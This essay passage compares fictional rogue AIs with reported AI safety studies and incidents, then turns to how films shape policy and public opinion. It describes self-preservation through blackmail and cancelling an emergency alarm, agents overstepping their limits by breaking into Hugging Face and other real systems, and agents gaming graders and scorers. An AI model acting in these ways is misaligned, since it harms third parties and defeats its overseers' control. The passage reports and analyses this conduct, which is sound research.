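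The two sides are closer than a contrast between normal technology and human extinction suggests. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Kapoor was in its writing group, although the report does not necessarily represent either man's views. Bengio and colleagues also treat deployment as a large part of the risk, including how critical the surrounding equipment is, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. By those measures, HAL was a high risk from the day *Discovery One* left for Jupiter, regardless of what anyone believed about its goals.

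## Threats and unauthorised access by real AI systems

In June 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, published tests in which AI models had access to a company's e-mail, a more ordinary form of access than HAL's. Many of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being switched off. The company and the executive in the tests were fictional, but in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several real organizations.

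A real AI system's motive is harder to establish than a fictional character's. Investigators mostly infer it from the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and that text may omit or misdescribe what drives the model's behavior.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave a model the job of handling a company's e-mail, along with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. The model could learn from the messages that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair. In one run, a Claude model warned Johnson that the board and others would receive proof of it, then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

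This is compellence in Schelling's sense, a threat meant to make someone act. The implied promise not to use the evidence is weak, because the model would still have it and could make another demand the next day.

The researchers ran a version of the scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the models as acting either to achieve their assigned goals or to preserve their autonomy. The researchers varied these two pressures separately and found that either could be enough to produce harmful behavior. Direct instructions against such behavior made it less common but did not eliminate it.

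Another test is closer to *2001*. The executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An automatic alarm calls for help. The model can cancel it, but its instructions allow this only for false alarms. Most models cancelled the alarm in at least some runs. *Literature Review*, an independent summary of the study, calls this "lethal inaction," which is too mild, because the man would have been rescued if the model had done nothing.

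The researchers acknowledged how contrived the scenario was. They had deliberately removed the harmless options, so a model had to either fail at its goal or hurt someone. They had also put the affair and the shutdown plan close together in a short set of messages, and a model might assume it was supposed to use whatever it had been given. They compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown early in a play must go off later. They knew of no case of such behavior in ordinary use.

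Models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably being tested. This makes it less likely that the blackmail was play-acting for the researchers. However, the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

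*Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* describes the results as a wake-up call for developers of AI agents. That seems fair as long as the 96 percent figure isn't read as a forecast. It is how often a model chose blackmail in a situation built to make blackmail the obvious move, and Anthropic later trained newer models not to do this. The study does establish that a model can come up with a threat against a person without anyone suggesting it.

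### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards its public products use, so that the results would show the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

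OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass and found one another in the process. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves.

OpenAI let two investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's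 servers, read some internal data and copied four private collections of code.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research computing system. Of these events, this is the most similar to SHODAN's seizure of the station that houses it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

As on Citadel Station, the first signs looked like separate technical problems. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test. They advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded and disabled a shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown party, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. OpenAI concedes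 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

People did regain control. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July and shut down the main model involved five days later. It had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and rebuild a group of its machines. The incident was expensive and embarrassing, but it falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

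### What the agents were after

METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 expressed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but for about 60 percent the main one was to learn how the scorer worked, and for about 30 percent, to find solutions or other agents' records.

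OpenAI, with a different emphasis, says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. METR's version explains more, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had also worked out how to produce the correct flag, but they did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way.

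About 700 agents attacked a company, largely to learn how to get past a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI had set up. Because there was no such check, the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The technical report traces the problem partly to training. OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research system, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some training tasks had rewarded the model for reaching the required result in a way nobody intended, and it probed its surroundings more often as training went on. This pattern closely matches the first step in the argument for loss of control.

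Neither investigation found an agent that set out to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Many agents nevertheless recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One of them explained its decision to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

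Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although METR found exceptions. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail a real researcher for access to data, because it regarded this as manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. No agent told a human, and a search of all the records found at most six that considered doing so.

Unlike the chess robot that guards its off switch, several agents also agreed when coordinating agents asked them to run experiments that would probably wreck their own tasks or end their runs. These volunteers often expected to fail their tasks anyway, so they had little instrumental reason to keep running.

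METR's findings have important limits. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarize them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception. It did not have time to check closely how the motives were sorted. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

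When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the products, though OpenAI both sells them and ran the test. It is less reassuring about research settings, where developers run their newest models with fewer safeguards.

### Real targets mistaken for simulated ones

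OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organizations, three in all. In each case the model was supposed to break into a fictional target and had been told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

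Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real.

| Model | Outcome | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then talked itself out of it |
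| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It went to considerable trouble to publish the software, and at one point tried to obtain money for a phone number it needed to open an account. This is a small example of an agent seeking resources as a means to an unrelated goal.

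Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is convincing for the research model, which stopped, although it went further than Anthropic would have liked before doing so. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the runs that continued did so because the model assumed the real system was part of the exercise, but its account describes that reasoning in only two of the four. The company also warns against reading much into the better behavior of its newest model, because three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

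Believing that a situation was artificial had opposite effects in Anthropic's two sets of results. Claude behaved better in the blackmail tests when it believed this, but in the 2026 incidents the same belief, which was false, gave Mythos 5 a reason to go ahead with an attack it had just called unacceptable. Teaching a model to recognize tests would therefore not make it safe, and could make it harder to tell how it behaves outside them.

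As at OpenAI, a test of dangerous abilities itself became dangerous at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organizations during the test, but knew of no resulting harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute ended the test runs after its security monitoring raised an alarm.

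### Obedience and superior status

In the accounts by METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, no AI system demanded obedience from people or claimed to be superior to them. The blackmail messages come closest to an ultimatum, but the only demand in them was that one man cancel a shutdown. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot did tell people to worship it, calling itself SupremacyAGI, after users prompted it to play that role.

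The agents in the Hugging Face attack gave orders to one another. One agent with an unusually large computing budget took over an earlier agent's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others, many of which passed parts of it on. Agents developed rules for announcing a plan and letting others veto it. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective," and later tried to postpone a risky experiment that it had promised to run. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

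This sounds like a line from a film, as does some of the agents' other language. They wrote of "sacrifice" and "permadeath" when discussing which of them should risk a failing grade, and one responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" The coordinating agent could not punish agents that refused. Its authority seems to have come from its budget, its information and the agents' general willingness to cooperate. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may explain much of that willingness.

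The agents made no demands on people, probably because they saw no use for people. Almost all their attempts at deception targeted automated graders and security checks, and METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive humans. Some of them had the means to threaten people, which Colossus would have used. One agent realized that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, but decided not to because of the ethical risk.

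Nobody had put these agents in charge of Hugging Face's servers, so in that respect they resemble the Entity more than HAL or SHODAN. Unlike the Entity, which has a plan for the world, they were trying to get a passing score.

### Simulated industrial equipment

Breaking into a software company is much easier than controlling a city's water supply. The best public evidence on the size of this difference comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. In one, "The Last Ones," a model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a simulated company network. UC Today describes another, "Cooling Tower," as a simulated disruption of industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

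In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on both. It was the first model to complete the attack on the company network, though only in a minority of attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The caution was justified, because the April failure apparently stood for only about a month. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in an update of 13 May, Mythos completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any leading model, and finished the attack on the company network in 6 of 10. This secondhand report warns that its figures still need to be confirmed against the original. If they are right,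 anyone who cited the April failure as proof that industrial equipment was out of reach was soon out of date. More capable models have appeared since.

A simulation leaves out much of what protects a real plant. AISI's ranges have no defenders who respond to the attack, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. Hugging Face's defenders, by contrast, shut the agents out within two days of the first commands on its servers. A power station or waterworks may also have operators on site, manual valves, and safety equipment independent of the main computers. These protections vary from plant to plant, so success against one simulated installation is weak evidence of how many real ones would be vulnerable.

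Completing Cooling Tower would show that a model can disrupt a plant in a simulation, but not that it could hold a working plant for a week against its operators. A single disruption can hurt many people, which is reason enough to worry about it. But to compel obedience, as Colossus does, an AI system would have to keep control of the equipment while people tried to take it back, and be able to stop the harm if they complied. An attack that wrecks a plant's cooling system would not meet the second condition, because the AI could no longer stop the harm.

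## How the stories reach news, campaigns and governments

Few people will read a technical report about AI agents looking for a scoring program. Most hear about such events from journalists, campaigners or politicians, some of whom explain them by mentioning a film. In the best-documented case of a film reaching a government, the danger was a teenager hacking by modem rather than a rogue AI.

### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

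In *WarGames* (1983), a boy looking for unreleased video games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. Officials have put the computer in charge of launching missiles because human crews might hesitate, and it keeps playing after he disconnects. Like Colossus, it controls nuclear missiles, but it never claims to be a god and is only trying to win the game.

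Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs President Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames* from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting with 16 members of Congress about arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think." After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of communications and computers, in September 1984.

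The film's warning originally came from a government adviser, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. He wrote in 1967 that once many users could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move around freely. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether anyone could really telephone NORAD's computer. He said yes, because some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning reached a president sixteen years after he wrote it, when the film was screened at Camp David. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker arranged the screening by telephoning the First Lady's office. The Reagans had been dinner guests of his parents when he was a child.

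Officials had been working on related problems for years. In 1976, President Ford's national security adviser ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to help protect private networks from Soviet eavesdropping (Aftergood, 2012, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*). A directive on protecting telecommunications followed in 1977. An early draft of Reagan's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1983), has a CIA routing sheet attached, dated 7 September 1983. The sheet, which does not mention the film, describes the work as a rewrite of the 1977 directive by a small group that first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening.

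These dates fit Kaplan's account, but they would also fit a routine revision. The 1977 directive covered telecommunications. The group added computers, which is the most suggestive detail because Reagan had asked about computer break-ins. According to the routing sheet, this addition significantly changed the scope and made the NSA's role controversial. Other people were also pressing for change. In later testimony published by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a GAO official recalled telling a House subcommittee in October 1983 that federal information security policy was inadequate. The film prompted the president's question and may have contributed to the speed and breadth of the answer. The expertise came from people who had long known about the problem. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's reply, was an old friend of Ware's.

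The directive addressed only half of the plot of *WarGames*. The signed White House text focuses first on computers connected to telecommunications systems, the kind the boy breaks into, and does not deal with whether a computer should control missiles. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, had told the screenwriters how much he liked their message about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that no film changed the president's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes the film led both superpowers to disconnect weapons from networks and involve more people in decisions, but he offers no evidence.

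The directive had made the NSA, an agency barred from spying on Americans, responsible for securing government, business and personal computers. Congress soon took away most of this role through a law sponsored by Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. The film also influenced a separate debate about hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it in 1984 while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It is easier to verify that a clip was shown at a hearing than what a president was thinking, but this doesn't prove that any member voted differently because of the film.

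### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked it in January 2025. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first film about the Entity, one weekend at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

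The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had helped inspire the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, went further and said his interest began with the film, although Reed had described him as worried before it started.

The White House had begun work on AI before that weekend. Popverse, an entertainment site, noted that the date of the viewing is unclear and that the order was months in the making. The Independent listed two meetings between Biden and his science advisers on AI, discussions at two cabinet meetings, and sessions with technology executives and advocates. In July, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems for safety. Biden had also seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice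 from three seconds of recording. The Entity also imitates a voice to deceive Ethan Hunt's team, so the film dramatized something Biden already knew was possible.

The political scientist Drezner used the Biden anecdote as his example in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, and the title fairly describes the anecdote. Reed was explaining a new policy to the press, and a film starring Tom Cruise made the explanation memorable. The evidence is also much weaker than for *WarGames*. After watching that film, Reagan asked a question in front of witnesses and got an answer within about a week, and a working group followed within three months. The evidence for Biden is one aide's recollection, which does not connect the film to any particular decision or line of the order.

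### Campaigners and headline writers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that began work in 2013, wants a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Its name sounds like a film title, and critics quickly accused it of scaremongering. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had noticed that scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and world politics but rarely investigated it. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) investigated the link in this campaign by interviewing leading campaigners and attending important campaign events.

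She had already given a preliminary answer in *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science fiction framing, rather than the organizations in the campaign. Her later article's references include a *Wall Street Journal* report headlined "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" and an *Economist* post called "Terminator or Robocop?"

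The press supplied most of the film imagery, but the campaign had chosen a name that encouraged it. The same references include "Robocop Hits the Right Messages," which Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published on its website in 2014. In a comment on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter said people in the campaign had described the "killer robots" label as mainly a way of engaging the media, and that it seemed to have worked.

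People on the other side of the debate also used the films. At a conference that Carpenter described on Duck of Minerva, the robotics professor Ronald Arkin, who favors developing autonomous weapons, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype." Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slideshow with a picture from *Terminator 2*. Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, had made a *Terminator* video in a personal capacity for an argument among lawyers about the burden of proof. Carpenter suggested that such jokes may help specialists stay on good terms when they disagree about deadly matters.

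She was trying out a list of possible effects drawn up by two other political scientists, Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann. At one extreme, officials know so little about a subject that a story determines the policy. A weaker effect occurs when people who already support a policy borrow metaphors from a story. The killer robots campaign looks like the weaker kind, because its members opposed the weapons for legal and moral reasons and used the films to get attention. Reagan's case falls between the two, because he knew little about computer networks and got his question from a film, but then put it to a general.

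The AI incidents of 2026 gave headline writers much more material than a diplomatic conference, but two of the headlines about the British government's tests were restrained. The technology site iTnews wrote that Mythos 5 had "targeted real developers," and Out-Law, a legal news service, wrote of "'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents." Neither headline alludes to a film. Both outlets write for professionals, so they are a poor guide to how tabloids or television covered the same events. Fortune, which has a wider readership, quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had not meant to cause damage, so a headline comparing it with Skynet would have misled readers about its motive.

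### Gods outside fiction

Religious language about AI has spread beyond novels and films, and some people use it much more seriously than others. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI." Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He thought the usual abbreviation, AGI (artificial general intelligence), failed to convey how large a change this would be.

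Hogarth's phrase attributes some of a god's powers to a machine without suggesting that it would want worship or should receive it. Like Omohundro's endless ways around constraints, the phrase sets no limit on the machine's abilities, so the claim is hard to test. Two months later the British government chose Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute. There is no evidence that the phrase won him the job. The institute's tests measure far more specific abilities than the phrase describes.

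Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, did have worship in mind when he filed papers in 2015 for a nonprofit religious organization called Way of the Future. After *Wired* magazine revealed its existence, a 2017 essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School reported that the organization planned to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence." The essay notes that "realization" could mean either building a god or discovering one that already exists. In Fredric Brown's "Answer," the computer uses a lightning bolt to establish itself as a god. Levandowski told *Wired* that his god would not make lightning or cause hurricanes, but that he didn't know what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

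The essay compares Levandowski's church with several fictional machines and finds the closest match in Forster's "The Machine Stops," where people choose to worship the Machine. That seems right, but Forster's worshippers depend on their Machine for air, while Levandowski's god did not exist yet. His church had no building and held no regular services. He dissolved it at the end of 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced that he was reviving it.

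Many more people talk about algorithms in religious terms without joining any group. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, published a 2020 study of Twitter posts by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm." One passenger used the phrase after getting an empty row on a long flight. Others used it when a platform showed their work to a large audience or offered them a good job. Singler treats these posts as signs of an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI, and as evidence against the idea that technology steadily displaces religion.

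Some of the posts are surely jokes, and a person can call a parking space a blessing without being religious. But even as a joke, the phrase describes a real dependence. A delivery driver whose income depends on an app's decisions, and who can neither inspect nor dispute them, has some reason to speak of favor. Of the story's three parts, this dependence is closest to leverage, though the scale is small and a company runs the app.

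Since 2025, journalists have documented people who sincerely treated chatbots as divine. In May, *Rolling Stone* reported on families who were losing relatives to spiritual fantasies developed in conversations with ChatGPT. One teacher said her partner believed that ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God, then at times that it was God, and finally that he himself was God. In June, *The New York Times* described a woman who asked ChatGPT to put her in touch with spirits and came to believe that one of them was her true partner. She treated the chatbot as a medium rather than a god.

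Reporters look for striking cases, and the teacher's account came from a worried partner, so these stories do not show how common such beliefs are. They do show a route to worship that is rare in the fiction, because the chatbots agreed with people rather than frightening them as AM and SHODAN do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Science fiction may have made it easier to imagine a talking machine as a god, but people reported messages from gods and spirits long before there were films about computers, and a lonely or unwell person can come to believe a chatbot is a god without having seen such a film.

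### Do films make bad rules?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained in 2016, just before the Academy Awards, that films might give policymakers bad ideas. ITIF's *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* warns that a fixation on doomsday plots could produce policy that slows innovation and weakens support for AI research. It jokingly proposes a new Oscar for the best technological apocalypse, with *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Terminator Genisys* among the nominees.

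ITIF offers one example of a politician relying on a film. At a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, a senator brought up *Armageddon*, in which a team tries to blow up an asteroid. A witness, Joan Johnson-Freese of the U.S. Naval War College, explained that the country should not respond to a real asteroid that way. The example does little to support the complaint, because an expert corrected the senator at the same hearing and ITIF does not identify any law that resulted from the mistake.

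*Armageddon* is also an example for the other side, because a film that is useless as a guide to stopping an asteroid can still persuade a committee to consult experts. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroids, a danger that few people then took seriously. He credits the films with helping to bring about public hearings. Kirby calls this the "WarGames Effect", in which experts use a frightening film to draw attention to a problem that people can still prevent.

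In a more developed version of the complaint, critics argue that decades of films about murderous computers have made the public too receptive to AI pauses, moratoria and licensing. People tend to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place, so a moratorium might outlast the reasons for it. Licences might protect large companies from new competitors. These worries are reasonable, but they would be just as reasonable if nobody had ever made a film about AI. The preference for existing arrangements can also keep a risky technology unregulated. To show that fiction had distorted a rule, a critic would have to find a part of the rule that makes sense only in the film. The requirement to share test results in Biden's order makes sense without the Entity.

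Defenders of fiction reply that it gives people words for concerns they already have. Carpenter made a version of this argument on Duck of Minerva in 2013. In a survey experiment, she had found that calling the weapons "killer robots" made almost no difference to people's opposition, and she concluded that campaigners were channeling public concern rather than manufacturing it. In another post, Carpenter pointed out that films and television show lethal robots in many ways, and suggested that the image of an uprising had become politically prominent because people were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* extends the point to other subjects, using Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go* (2005), about people raised to be organ donors.

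The reply is persuasive about killer robots, where the worry is easy to state without a film. It is less persuasive about the future of AI in general, because many people may have had no view until a film gave them one. A reader commenting on Carpenter's post also pointed out that borrowed comic-book language can make a serious danger easy to dismiss. Reagan was describing a real problem, but his listeners were trying not to smile.

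Fiction also provides far more familiar references for some AI dangers than for others. An official warning about a computer that disobeys can mention HAL or Skynet, and almost everyone will understand. The nearest equivalent for a gradual loss of influence to systems that do as they are told is Forster's 1909 story, which most people would not recognize.

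## What studies find about the effect on public opinion

Stories about rogue AI could affect an audience in at least four ways. They could make people more afraid, change what they expect AI to do, give them pictures of the future they would not have formed themselves, or change which policies they support. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, someone may picture a robot uprising in great detail without expecting one, or want strict rules while expecting nothing worse than job losses.

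Many people say they learned about AI partly from films and television. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted with the polling company Ipsos in July 2019. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, almost as many as from television reports (42 percent) and more than from articles (32 percent). Only 13 percent mentioned using products that contain AI. Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which 19 percent of people had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Both surveys are older than ChatGPT, and far more people now know AI from using it.

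### Fear

The same survey asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About 23 percent of people gave an answer that the researchers classed as worried. Some of the answers mentioned Skynet or AI taking over. One American wrote that in fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly," and an Australian was "Fearful of our future robot overlords."

Worry appeared in 30 to 33 percent of answers in the United States, Canada, Australia and France, but in only 14 percent in South Korea, 11 percent in Nigeria and 9 percent in India. People in all these countries can watch Hollywood films, so films alone are unlikely to explain the difference. South Koreans often wrote about smart homes and AI assistants, which suggests that everyday use matters too. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the online panels in India and Nigeria overrepresented city dwellers, and Indian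 panel members are known for giving answers they think will please.

A survey like this cannot show that a film frightened anyone, because researchers did not decide at random who saw it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned people to read different news headlines in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

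Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased decisions. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

This is good evidence against the complaint as a claim about individual readers. It is weaker evidence about politics, since a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can find time for two bills. The experiments also used headlines, which present their claims as news, whereas the audience of *Colossus* knows the story is made up. Fiction might frighten people less for that reason, or more because a film holds their attention for two hours.

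In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. This figure doesn't show how many expected AI to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 50 has good reason to be concerned but still thinks it very unlikely. The figure also leaves out people who expect AI to escape control without killing everyone, and includes people who mainly fear what humans will do with AI. YouGov ran the poll a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the results don't show how the public reacted to that attack.

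### What people expect

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked about loss of control more directly. For their experiment, they recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of text, and answered more questions.

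Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. For two of these groups, the explanations described the systems in human terms. For example, one passage stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The fifth group, of 97 people, read published warnings about AI, including Anthropic's account of the models that blackmailed an executive.

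Human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the answers about losing control were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Critics have long objected to writing that an AI "thinks" or "wants" something, and such wording may still mislead people who see it every day for years, which a single reading session cannot test.

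The warnings clearly changed some opinions. After reading them, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues found the result on loss of control inconclusive, because the data were only about 1.5 times as probable if the warnings had no effect as if they had one. The averages for all five groups help explain why. Higher numbers mean more agreement that people may lose control, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

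| Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, including the one that had just read about blackmail, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off, which fewer people would agree with whatever they had read.

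Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same questions and all five groups started at nearly the same level. The people who read the warnings ended with the highest average. Their agreement fell 0.15 to 0.27 points less than that of people who read about language models, who are the fairest comparison. This suggests that the warnings did make people more likely to expect a loss of control, and that the harder questions hid the effect. The evidence is tentative because Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, the warning group was small, and the reading test removed 3 percent of that group but 12 to 19 percent of the people who read about language models.

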